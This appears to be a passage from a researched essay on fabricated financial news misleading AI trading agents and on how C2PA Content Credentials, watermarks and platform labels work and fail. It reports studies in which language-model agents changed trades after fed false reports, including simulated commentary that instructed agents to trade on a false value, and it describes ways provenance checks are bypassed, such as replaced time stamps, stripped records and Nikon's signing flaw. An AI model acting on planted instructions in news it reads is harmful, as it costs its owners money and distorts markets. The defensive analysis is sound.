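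In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect with subtler misinformation, in a simulation of Bitcoin trading over 60 days in 2023. The misinformation changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (27%). When the agent also received a summary of recent prices to compare with the news, the misinformation changed 11 (18%). The summary may have helped, but chance could easily produce a difference of five decisions.

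The agent earned 22% with this misinformation and 23.5% without it. With three other kinds it earned between 40% and 53%, so its profit over two months is a poor measure of how easily misinformation can influence it.

### Form is cheap to copy

An agent that acts on a report because the report names a source treats the name as a signal of quality, much as employers treated a careful proposal. But a forger can type the name as easily as a reporter can, so it fails Spence's condition for an informative signal. If agents act on reports that merely look credible, forgers will produce them, and the cost of a convincing fake, K in the entry condition, falls to almost nothing. Only the expected penalty then limits the number of fakes.

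Software that judges each text by itself can't solve this problem. Zhang and Stadie showed passages one at a time to four models and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fakes but also 46% of the genuine passages. At those rates, if one article in a hundred is fake, only about 2% of the articles they flag would be fake.

Models told that exactly one of five passages was fake picked the right one 94% of the time, so the invented articles differed from genuine news in some way. But detection failed with fakes that stayed closer to genuine reporting. A filter removed 35% of those fakes and 34% of genuine passages, so its flags were almost no evidence that an article was a fake of this kind. The general reason, according to Wang and Saxena, is that a false report and a true report of the same event can contain the same words.

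Filtering also removes genuine news on ordinary days. It reduced the share of opposing stock forecasts that switched, from 74% to 23%, but it discarded 47% of the fresh genuine articles that the researchers added as a test. Investors' caution had a similar drawback after the 2014 scandal, when they traded less on honest Seeking Alpha articles.

An agent can do better by looking beyond the text, for example for a company filing, a report from an outlet that made its own inquiries, or a signed record of origin. Its owner can also limit how much it stakes on one unconfirmed report. The agent that Wang and Saxena tested committed about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power to a trade based on a single fabricated story. A 10% cap would have limited the trade to $2,000 even if nobody checked whether the story was true, though the owner would also have earned less from genuine news. Wang and Saxena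 recommend such limits but did not test them.

### Why many agents may make the same mistake

If a thousand traders make unrelated mistakes, most of the mistakes cancel out. Agents that read the same news through the same few models may all make the same one. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, by Ross, So and colleagues (2026), expresses the difference in a formula. If N agents make errors of variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

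ρ × σ² + (1 − ρ) × σ² / N.

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first does not. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), an earlier survey by Wang and Saxena, cites a measurement in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If all pairs are equally correlated, that implies a ρ of about 0.68. At that correlation, a million forecasters would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

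Using models from different companies may not make trading decisions much more varied. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and compared the part of each decision that the gap between price and value did not explain. This part was more similar between more capable models, and two models from one company were not measurably more alike than two from different companies. *Agentic Trading* (2026) adds that similar agents could also sell together if their stop-loss orders trigger at similar prices.

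*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), however, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. This would protect a market from agents that copy one another's trades, but not if the agents all got their information from the same fabricated article.

The experiments on fabricated news described so far used past prices, so the agents' orders could not move the market and nobody could profit by trading against them. Ross and colleagues added both effects in a simulated market for one asset, where AI agents traded alongside others who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as the share of AI agents rose. The researchers then gave every agent the same false commentary in each round, claiming that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than the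 data showed. When AI agents did all the trading, the average pricing error reached five to seven times its baseline.

The simulation is harsher than most real episodes. The false commentary never stopped, nobody contradicted it, and it included instructions for agents to trade on the lower value. The simulation had no informed traders to buy the underpriced asset. After the AP hoax, by contrast, a denial came within minutes.

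The effect of fabricated news on a share price also depends on the company's size. Suppose 1,500 agents, equal to 1% of the agent accounts opened at Robinhood by September, each traded $16,000 on the same fabricated story. Their combined orders of $24 million would barely affect Apple's share price, but could substantially move that of a company worth $41 million, the average in Clarke and colleagues' study of paid articles.

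### Evidence from live markets

Evidence from real trading comes mainly from ChatGPT outages. These happen for reasons unrelated to share prices, so researchers can compare trading with and without ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds that prices absorb information more slowly during outages, which suggests that investors' use of ChatGPT normally speeds this up. In the paper's theoretical model, wider use of language models also makes trading errors more alike, so markets become more efficient at first and less efficient once too many people use the models.

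Interactive Brokers' *Can LLM-Based Trading Systems Increase Market Volatility?* (2026) argues that language models may matter to markets mainly because they lead many investors to interpret the same information in the same way at the same time. As evidence, it cites a preprint by Xiaoxue He, who also used ChatGPT outages and concluded that the chatbot synchronises private investors' beliefs and trades.

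These outage results concern everyday chatbot use, mostly by people who still place their own orders, and they do not isolate the effect of false reports. A direct test would be hard to justify. Zhang and Stadie decided against one because it would have meant publishing fabricated financial news on the open web.

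## How Content Credentials work and what a signature proves

Zhang and Stadie found that software can't reliably identify fabricated news from the text alone. A trader who can't judge a file by its content can still ask where it came from. Engineers call a record of a file's origin and later changes its provenance. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The Linux Foundation hosts the coalition, and its participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

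C2PA's public name for the records is Content Credentials. Its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists 2.4 as the current version of the standard, which covers photographs, video, sound, PDFs and Office documents. The records rely on two older tools, hashes and digital signatures.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits. SHA-256, one of three functions that C2PA allows, always produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. There are about 10^77 possible hashes. A forger testing a billion trillion videos a second would need about 10^48 years to find a different video with the same hash.

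Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone doesn't show who made a file. For that, a signer needs two linked numbers: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, define the two operations roughly as follows:

signature = Sign(private key, data)

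Verify(public key, data, signature) = true or false

Under one definition, a signature scheme is unforgeable if someone who has the public key and one signed message has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature for a different message. The signed message can be a short list of file hashes, so one signature protects every file whose hash is on the list.

### How a video gets its record

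Suppose a listed company films its chief executive announcing that this year's profit will be €150 million instead of the expected €200 million. The company's video software supports Content Credentials. Version 2.3 of the technical specification (C2PA, 2026) sets out what the software must do.

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One might give the program that created the video, and another might record that somebody cropped it. An assertion can also disclose that AI generated the content.
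2. It computes a hash of the video and stores it as a further assertion. This ties the record to one particular file, so C2PA calls it a hard binding. The hash skips the part of the file that will hold the record, because a record can't contain its own hash.
3. It draws up a claim, which lists the assertions together with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. The signature protects the claim, the claim contains the hashes of the assertions, and one assertion contains the hash of the video. A change to any of them therefore leaves a mismatch.
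5. It can ask a time-stamping authority, an outside service, to confirm with a second signature when the first one was in existence.
6. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest, the technical name for a Content Credential, and embeds this in the file.

If an editor shortens the video with compatible software, the software writes and signs a second manifest that contains the first as the record of an "ingredient". After several edits, a file can carry a chain of manifests that goes back to the camera.

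A checker can compare only the latest hash with the file, because the earlier versions are usually unavailable. The editing software has to check each ingredient when opening it and store the result, so viewers depend on the most recent signer for much of the history. An editor may remove some earlier assertions, for example to protect a witness's identity. The new claim must note the removal, and nobody may remove the list of edits or the hard binding.

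### Certificates and the trust list

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed the file. To find out whose key it is, a checker needs a certificate, which is a signed statement from a certificate authority that links the matching public key to a named holder. Another authority may have certified the first, and so on up to one the checker already trusts.

C2PA publishes one trust list of authorities that issue certificates to makers of hardware and software, and another of time-stamping authorities (C2PA, 2025). The specification distinguishes three levels. A manifest is "well-formed" if it follows the rules of the format. It is "valid" if the signature also checks out, nobody has changed the manifest since it was signed, and the checker hasn't found that the issuer revoked the certificate. It is "trusted" if the certificate also leads back to an accepted authority,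 regardless of whether the content is true.

The name on the certificate usually belongs to a product, such as a camera or an editing program. C2PA leaves the identity of people and organisations out of its core standard, partly for privacy, and refers those who want to include it to extensions. One of these, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person or company add their own signature over chosen assertions. The company in the example needs something like this, because investors care little which program exported the video.

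Checkers should also let users add other lists of authorities. A stock exchange could in principle publish one for its listed companies, and a checker using it could show investors whether a signature came from one of those companies.

### One video and its copies

Suppose the company has added its own signature and somebody uploads different versions of the video to a checker.

| File | What the checker shows | What the viewer can conclude |
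|---|---|---|
| The original | Trusted, with the company's name | The company's key signed exactly this file |
| An altered copy | The hash does not match | This is not the file the company signed |
| A copy without its record | No Content Credentials found | Nothing about who made it |
| A fake that a forger signed with a home-made certificate | Valid, but from an unknown issuer | Somebody signed this file |
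| A fake that a forger signed with a product on the trust list | Trusted, without the company's name | That product signed this file |

In the altered copy, somebody has replaced a second of sound so that the chief executive promises €250 million. The checker would show the same mismatch if a messaging app had compressed the video. A mismatch proves that the file has changed, but viewers still have to find out whether the change affects its meaning.

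A forger has little reason to leave a broken Content Credentials record in place, because deleting it is easy and C2PA states that the standard does not protect against complete removal. The video then looks like one that nobody ever signed. A viewer who knows that the company signs all its videos would become suspicious, but others would have no reason to.

C2PA uses soft bindings to recover lost records. A soft binding links a file to a stored copy of its record. The publisher can either hide a watermark in the picture or sound, or store a fingerprint, a numerical summary that hardly changes when the file is compressed. A service could then recognise a video that has lost its record and retrieve the stored copy. But an altered version of the video would probably lead to the same record, because it closely resembles the original. A soft binding therefore helps a viewer find the original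 and compare the two, but it can't show that they are identical.

For plain text, the specification stores the record in characters that don't show on screen. The record is lost when someone reads the text aloud, as a CNBC anchor did on television with the false tariff headline in 2025.

The last row of the table is the most dangerous for investors because the word "trusted" appears beside a fake. To spot it, viewers have to notice that the company's name is missing or slightly wrong. The hoaxer who called his invented firm PTG Capital Partners relied on readers not looking closely.

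### Signed records, watermarks and detectors

People often confuse signed records with watermarks, which AI companies can build into their generators' output, and with detection programs, which estimate from the content alone whether AI made it.

| Tool | Who has to cooperate | What a positive result supports | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | The signer | This key signed exactly this file | Whether the file once had a record |
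| AI watermark | The company that runs the generator | That generator probably made or changed the file | Whether another generator made it, or somebody removed the mark |
| Detector | Nobody | The file resembles known AI output | Whether AI made it without leaving the usual traces |

Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that signatures and AI watermarks work in opposite ways. A signature should fail when somebody alters the file, while a watermark should survive the change. Checking a signature gives a yes or no, whereas a watermark detector estimates how likely the pattern would be to appear in a file with no watermark.

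That estimate can be very strong. Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta, hides 256 bits in an image. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) counted the watermark as present if software recovered at least 75% of the bits correctly. On 500 unmarked images, the software got 50.2% right on average, about what random guessing would give. If it is guessing each bit at random, an unmarked image would reach 75% less than once in a quadrillion tries. Text is harder to watermark because there are fewer ways to vary a sentence without changing its meaning than to vary the pixels of a picture, and computer code leaves even less room.

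The absence of a watermark is weak evidence that content is real. People can use generators that don't add one, and Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks. People may also be able to add an AI watermark to a genuine video to discredit it, which would be a new way to benefit from the liar's dividend.

Fairoze and colleagues wanted to combine the strengths of signed records and watermarks in a mark that nobody can forge without the key, that survives ordinary processing, and that anyone can check. Signed records have the first and third properties but get lost in processing. Watermarks survive it, but their owners keep the detectors private because publishing them would help attackers. As of February 2025, no existing scheme had all three properties.

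Fairoze and colleagues' design computes a numerical summary of an image, signs it, and hides the summary and signature in a watermark. A checker verifies the signature, summarises the image again and compares the two summaries. The researchers prove that this works if the summary method is good enough, but existing methods are not, since an attacker can craft a different image with nearly the same summary.

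Detectors can check any file without anyone's cooperation. But they look for flaws that AI companies are trying to remove, so their accuracy can fall with each new generation of models. Fairoze and colleagues note that such programs also commonly flag human writing as AI-made. Even a perfect detector would be little help to an investor judging the chief executive's video, because a company may use AI to tidy up an accurate announcement, and an impostor can film a false one with an ordinary camera.

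### The Nikon certificates

In August 2025 Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera. Nikon said the service was mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure function could make it sign pictures it had not taken. He later used the flaw to get a valid Nikon signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

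Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. As a result, photographers' genuine pictures lost their proof of origin along with the pug picture. Cameras that already held a certificate could still sign pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service.

The larger problem was that checking software could look up whether a certificate was still valid, but did not do so by default. Horshack's pictures failed when he turned on this lookup. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date Nikon's revocation of the certificate to November 2025. When they later tested a picture that Horshack's camera had signed, Adobe's checker still reported the signature as valid. A second checker, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

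C2PA made it optional to look up whether a certificate has been revoked. This protects privacy, because a checker that asks an authority about a certificate reveals which signer's files somebody is viewing. The specification recommends that the signing software fetch proof that the certificate is valid and store it in the file. That proof dates from the moment of signing, so it can't reflect a problem discovered later. Golaszewski and colleagues would let checkers download a complete list of revoked certificates, which wouldn't reveal whose files somebody is viewing. The specification forbids signing software to use such lists because they can be large and slow to download.

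### Other errors by checkers

Golaszewski and colleagues examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard using formal methods, a way of proving mathematically what an attacker can and can't do. They found several faults besides the revocation problem.

Somebody can replace the time stamp on a Content Credential without breaking the record, because the time stamp protects the signature but nothing in the signed data refers back to the time stamp. In one test on a signed image, a public checker displayed the replacement date without a warning. An old profit warning with a fresh time stamp could mislead traders as the undated United article did in 2008. A company can protect itself by putting the date in an assertion, which the signature covers.

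A signature does not protect the parts of a file that the hash skips. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves a photo's location out of the hash so that users can delete it later. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one picture, and a checker displayed the false place. Under the specification, a signer vouches only for what is in its own assertions, which did not include the location. Viewers who see the location beside a valid signature are unlikely to know this.

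Genuine files can fail validation too. An image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. Signing certificates expire, and a checker then needs a reliable time stamp to confirm that the file was signed while its certificate was valid. A company whose signed videos stop passing after a year would find it harder to prove what its chief executive said.

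C2PA certifies products, but Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification rests largely on what the makers report, without an examination of the source code. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. The January 2026 version of the standard included some of their suggestions, but the April version did not address the remaining concerns.

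Their conclusion is sound for old files and for stolen or misused keys, but it is probably too strict for a video that a company released an hour ago. None of these faults lets an outsider change the picture or sound and keep the company's signature. To do that, a forger would need the company's key or a flaw like Nikon's in the product that holds it.

### True records of misleading pictures

Other failures occur even when the cryptography and the checker work correctly. If somebody displays an AI-made picture on a good screen and photographs it, a record that the camera took that photograph at that time is accurate. Golaszewski and colleagues distinguish provenance, the history of a file, from whether its content truthfully represents real events, and a signed photograph of a screen can have accurate provenance while showing an event that never happened. The specification allows a record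 to include a depth map, which measures how far away each part of a scene was and might expose a flat screen, but only if the camera makes one.

A record can also mislead by leaving something out. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with AI, added Pixel Seal's watermark, and signed them with a record that mentioned only an edit in a photo program. The standard does not require signers to disclose AI use. All 500 records were valid, and the watermark detector found the watermark in every image. When the researchers uploaded one image to the public Content Credentials checker, it appeared as a human edit. The only warning was that the checker did not recognise the issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. A certificate from the trust list would have removed that warning.

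Anyone who checks both signals can easily find the contradiction. A simple rule that compared the record with the watermark classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including images that the researchers had cropped or compressed before signing. But the test was easy, because all the files came from the same 500 pictures, and the researchers used a single strong watermark and knew which bits to look for. The rule also can't determine which signal is wrong. A photographer who used AI to remove a lamp post might produce the same contradiction as someone passing off an invented scene as real.

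### Vouching for a file and vouching for the facts

A valid signature from a known company is strong evidence that the company vouches for the file and that nobody has changed the picture or sound since signing. In the first section's example, a perfect check of origin raised credence in a report from about 0.86 to 0.95. Credence in a report that passed would still be 0.94 if one forgery in ten also passed, and 0.90 if half did.

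A forger who gets past the check earns slightly more than before, because traders believe signed reports more readily. With a $1 million position and a claim worth 10%, the gain rises from about $86,000 to $94,000. The check deters forgers mainly by making a convincing fake harder to produce. Anyone can write a false headline, but signing one in a company's name requires a stolen key or an unrepaired flaw.

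Under Spence's condition, a signature can show who signed a statement but not whether the statement is true. Signing is easy for the owner of a key and very hard for an impostor, so a signature distinguishes between them. But a company can sign a false profit figure as easily as a true one. Wirecard could have signed every one of its denials, and each signature would have been valid.

Trading programs that take data from an authenticated source face the same limit. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches New York's weather from a particular website. The program can prove that the report came from that site, but not that it is raining in New York. The paper adds that the source's trustworthiness can often serve as a proxy for the accuracy of its data.

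Signing does make it harder for a dishonest company to disown a video. If a figure the chief executive gives in a signed video turns out to be false, the company can hardly dismiss it as a deepfake. It would have to claim that somebody had stolen its signing key, and outsiders could at least ask when it had reported the theft.

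## Who signs, who checks, and what happens to unsigned content

Signatures can change how people judge unsigned files. If most honest companies sign their videos, viewers have reason to suspect a company that doesn't, even if it merely uses old software. That suspicion should grow as more of the honest senders sign, but it matters only if someone checks for a signature.

### Why silence can count as bad news

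Sanford Grossman, who had written the paper on informed traders with Stiglitz, and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. In both papers, sellers can prove the quality of their goods or keep quiet, but they can't lie.

Suppose goods are worth anything from 0 to 100, spread evenly, and buyers can't see which is which. If every seller keeps quiet, buyers pay the average of 50. Anyone with goods worth more than 50 then gains by proving it. The goods without proof are now worth 25 on average, so sellers with goods worth more than 25 prove theirs too, and this unravelling continues until only sellers of the worst goods keep quiet.

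Voluntary disclosure can stall for several reasons. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added a cost of disclosing. If proof costs 10 in this example, sellers whose goods are worth less than 20 keep quiet. Buyers value those sellers' goods at 10, the group's average, so a seller with goods worth 15 gets 10 by keeping quiet but only 5 after paying for proof.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) models investors who don't know whether a manager has anything to disclose. The same reasoning applies to sellers who may or may not be able to prove what their goods are worth. If values were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and half of the sellers had no means of proof, buyers would pay about 41 for unproved goods. Sellers who could prove only a lower value would keep quiet, because buyers couldn't distinguish them from sellers without proof.

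### Ninety genuine reports and ten fakes

Similar reasoning applies to signatures, although a signature proves who made a report rather than how good it is. In the earlier example, 90 of every 100 reports are genuine and accurate, 10 are fakes, and a fully believed report moves the price by 10%. Here we assume that forgers can't sign.

| Share of genuine reports signed | Unsigned reports | Credence in an unsigned report | Jump after an unsigned report | Gain from signing one more report |
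|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 genuine, 10 fake | 90% | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Half | 45 genuine, 10 fake | 82% | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 4.5 genuine, 10 fake | 31% | 3.1 | 6.9 |

*Jumps and gains are in points, with the old price at 100. A signed report always moves the price by 10.*

Each signer gains one point compared with a world without signatures. When half of the honest senders sign, they gain 45 points in total. Forgers lose only 8 of those points, and the honest senders who didn't sign lose the other 37. When 95% sign, the signers gain about 86 points, 59 of them from forgers. The few honest senders who still don't sign lose almost 6 points each.

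The damage to honest senders shrinks if forgers respond to their lower profits. Under the entry condition from the first section, forgers stop when credence falls to the level where a fake is no longer profitable, for example 90%. If half of the honest senders sign, only 5 fakes are still worth making, credence in unsigned reports returns to 90%, and honest senders lose nothing. But forgers take time to adjust, and those with a political motive may not care about profit.

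The same adjustment by forgers weakens the pressure to sign, because signing is then worth one point no matter how many others sign. Suppose signing costs a sender the equivalent of 1.5 points. If the number of fakes stayed at 10, the first signer would lose money, but everyone would want to sign once 37% of the others had. A stock exchange that required signatures could push its companies past that point, after which they would sign voluntarily. But if forgers adjust quickly, the gain never reaches 1.5 points, and companies stop signing as soon as the requirement ends.

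Signing is also worth less when some viewers never check signatures. If only a tenth of the money in a market responded to signatures, signing would be worth a tenth as much, so a sender would gain at most one point even if all the others signed. Traders might overcome this, because a few well-funded ones who check can profit by trading against the rest and move the price. On a social network, people who check photographs have no similar way to make up for those who don't.

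### Who can sign in late 2026

The Leica M11-P, which went on sale in October 2023, was the first consumer camera with Content Credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Sony released the first camcorder that signs video in 2025. ITmedia NEWS (2026), a Japanese technology site, reports that Sony has since extended video signing to some of its mirrorless and cinema cameras. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone also signs its photos. Nikon's first attempt ended when its certificates were revoked.

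Apple chose not to rely on C2PA. On 9 September 2026 it announced Reference Image, according to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026). The feature works only on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and the photographer has to switch it on. Apple (2026) explains that the sensor signs the pixels at capture, before the phone's software can change them. Apple's servers then turn the data into a viewable picture without anyone at Apple being able to see it.

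The phone also fetches a signed time stamp about every 15 minutes and requests another one after the shot, so the photographer must have taken the picture between the two. This would expose an old picture passed off as new. In the first few minutes of a crisis, though, the time stamps might not show whether the picture came before or after the reported event.

Apple objects to C2PA's signed records for two reasons. Cameras attach them after processing the picture, and viewers may not notice a failure anywhere in the later chain of editing. The records can also link a photographer in danger to a particular device or name. Nikon's signed picture of a flying pug supports the first objection. But Apple's system gives viewers another kind of record to look for, and so few photographs will carry it that its absence will mean little.

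Makers of AI tools have moved faster than makers of cameras. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, generated pictures and videos with ten popular tools in September. Six of the tools, including those of OpenAI, Google and Adobe, attached Content Credentials to their files, three used simpler metadata, and one added only a visible watermark. Apple has adopted SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, for AI-made pictures on its own devices, according to TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026).

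In newsrooms the record often gets lost between the camera and the viewer. Reuters and Sony have demonstrated a system that carries signed live video to the editing desk with little delay, and more of the photographs that reach broadcasters now arrive with records. But ITmedia NEWS reports that Adobe Premiere is the only editing program that supports them, and that specialist news software does not. A station would also have to upgrade its archives, video servers and encoders, and find a way to keep the record in the broadcast signal.

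The British government began a trial in October 2026 to help journalists and the public check whether digital content really came from the government. Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, an announcement dated 6 October, said that officials would attach records to some content over the following weeks. The government has not published results. Readers have to open a separate tool, such as Adobe's, to see the records.

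### What platforms do with the records

Most people see pictures on social networks, which process every upload and can delete the record when they do. Four tests measured how often the networks told users that a file was AI-made. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters posted a clip from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, ran a larger test the same month and repeated it in March 2026 for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded the files from their ten tools on 21 September.

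| Test | What the testers uploaded | How much the platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video to eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, in 59 uploads to four platforms | Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41%; 61% overall |

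The tests used different files, so the rising figures don't measure progress exactly, but Instagram seems to have improved. In March it labelled 15 of 105 images from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September it labelled all five files from the same three companies, which would be nearly impossible if its rate were still 14%. The upload method may have helped, though, because Indicator found that the upload device affected the result.

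Many failures occurred because platforms did not read one another's signals. Meta's generator marks its images with a metadata field that the press standards body IPTC designed. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. In September, OpenAI's files carried ordinary metadata, Content Credentials and two kinds of watermark, yet TikTok and YouTube left all the files unlabelled.

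Labels can also be hard to find. In a wider sample of posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that users could see only 60% of Instagram's AI labels directly, with the rest one or two clicks away in the post's description. In searches on subjects such as war and floods, they judged 43 posts to be deepfakes, of which the platforms had labelled 14. The deepfakes they found across the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

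Platforms rarely preserve the record itself, and all eight in the Washington Post test deleted it. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts about a day after uploading them, most of the original signals were gone, except the watermarks that OpenAI's and Google's tools can read. TikTok was the only platform that consistently attached a new record of its own label. X, where the false tariff headline and the post from the SEC's hijacked account appeared, left the C2PA coalition after Elon Musk bought the company.

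All four tests used AI-made files, but unravelling depends on what happens to genuine files that are signed. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that LinkedIn shows Content Credentials when a file has them. On other platforms, a photographer's signature would probably disappear too.

Whether viewers can see a signature matters as much as how many people sign. Suppose 95% of genuine senders sign, but viewers see the signature on only 61% of those files, the share of uploads that the platforms labelled in September. Then 58% of genuine files appear signed, and an unsigned file is still 79% likely to be genuine, compared with 31% if viewers saw every signature. Near-universal signing would look to viewers much like signing by half of genuine senders, and senders whose records the platform deleted would get no credit for signing.

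### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to put a machine-readable mark on everything the systems produce. It also requires people and firms who use such a system to make a deepfake to visibly disclose that it is AI-generated. Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and a four-month grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December. The platform tests therefore took place before the marking duty applied to many existing tools.

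The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 define deepfakes to include realistic scenes that could plausibly have happened, even if they show no particular person. A voluntary code of practice supplies standard EU icons for the visible label. The Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, and Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the exemption may cover a large share of those who post deepfakes.

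Platforms fall under a different law, the Digital Services Act. It requires those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce serious risks, such as those to elections and public security. It lists prominent labels for deepfakes as one possible measure but does not require them. The Commission's election guidelines also recommend that a label stay attached when someone reshares the post.

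California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after an amendment postponed it. The act requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden marks in the pictures, video and sound their systems generate, and to offer users a visible mark. The amendment also requires platforms to make any data on a file's origin "conspicuously available" and bars them from knowingly stripping it. These platform duties start on 1 January 2027, though The Washington Post expected them to start in 2026. A year later, makers of new cameras and phones will have to let buyers mark their own pictures.

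These laws mostly concern labels for AI-generated content, while the signatures discussed so far identify genuine content. Signing genuine reports makes people trust unsigned ones less, but labelling AI content makes them trust unlabelled content more, including any fakes the labelling missed.

Suppose 30 of the 90 genuine reports contain AI-assisted pictures, all 10 fakes are AI-made, and platforms label 61% of AI content. A labelled report then has only a 75% chance of being genuine, so honest users of AI lose credibility. An unlabelled report has a 95% chance of being genuine, up from 90% before the law. A forger who removes the mark therefore earns slightly more than before, because readers trust unlabelled reports more.

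### The privacy objection

In July 2026, WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to document human rights abuses, published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which sets out seven scenarios where records of origin expose the people who made the content. Masnick (2026) quotes two of them at length in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*.

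In one scenario, a film-maker enters her name when she installs an editing program. By default, the program adds her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. When she tries to send a press freedom group a clip of managers confronting workers anonymously, the file includes her name.

The other scenario concerns a human rights organisation that leaves its name off footage from a war zone but signs its work elsewhere. Both sets of files identify the same editing program, and the organisation is well known to be present in the region. If only three groups there use that program, anyone trying to trace the anonymous footage has only three candidates to consider.

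Viewers also take a risk, because checking a record online can reveal to the checking service who looked at which file. The report also warns that a government could require signed identity for publishing without any change to the standard.

C2PA replies that nobody has to give a name. Its *Due Diligence Actions* lists anonymous and pseudonymous signing and the removal of sensitive details among its protections. The coalition's guiding principles, reproduced in WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, say the specification must not require identity. Paquin's *Privacy for C2PA signers* (2026) examines how far this anonymity can go. One aim is to let a photographer prove that she works for an agency such as Reuters without the agency being able to tell which photographer she is, so that no court could force it to name her.

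WITNESS doesn't oppose such records. Its *Trustworthy by Design* records that Jacobo Castellanos, who presented the report at the launch, called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust" and asked for safeguards while companies are still building the system.

The replies deal well with what the standard permits. But a software maker can still choose the default that exposed the film-maker, and cryptography can't enlarge the small group of people who use a certain program in a certain region. Apple says outsiders can't tell whether two of its reference images came from the same phone. That would help with the second problem, at least where many people own that phone.

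Unravelling also undermines the idea that signing is optional. If 95% of genuine footage carried a named signature, a witness could still stay anonymous, but viewers would have good reason to think her footage was fake. She is one of the people in Dye's model who can't offer proof, and she is worse off the more others sign. A listed company doesn't have this problem, because it wants investors to see its name.

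### How people read labels and records

The calculations so far depend on people interpreting a signature or label correctly. Feng and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, an online experiment with 595 people in the United States and Britain. Participants judged social media posts with and without information about where the pictures came from. The information often made them doubt deceptive pictures, as intended, especially when it showed that a picture combined several images.

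When the record was incomplete or invalid, however, some participants stopped believing honest pictures because they confused the reliability of the record with the reliability of the content. A photographer whose record breaks because a messaging app compressed the file could therefore be worse off than one who never signed.

Labels for AI content cause a similar error. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people. The label made participants rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant no human had supervised the writing.

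People also draw conclusions from a missing label. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines and found that participants believed the unmarked ones slightly more. That study tested fact-check warnings, but Rijsbosch and colleagues cite newer research in which AI labels had the same side effect. They also cite studies in which users said they valued the labels and learned from them, so the case against labelling is far from settled.

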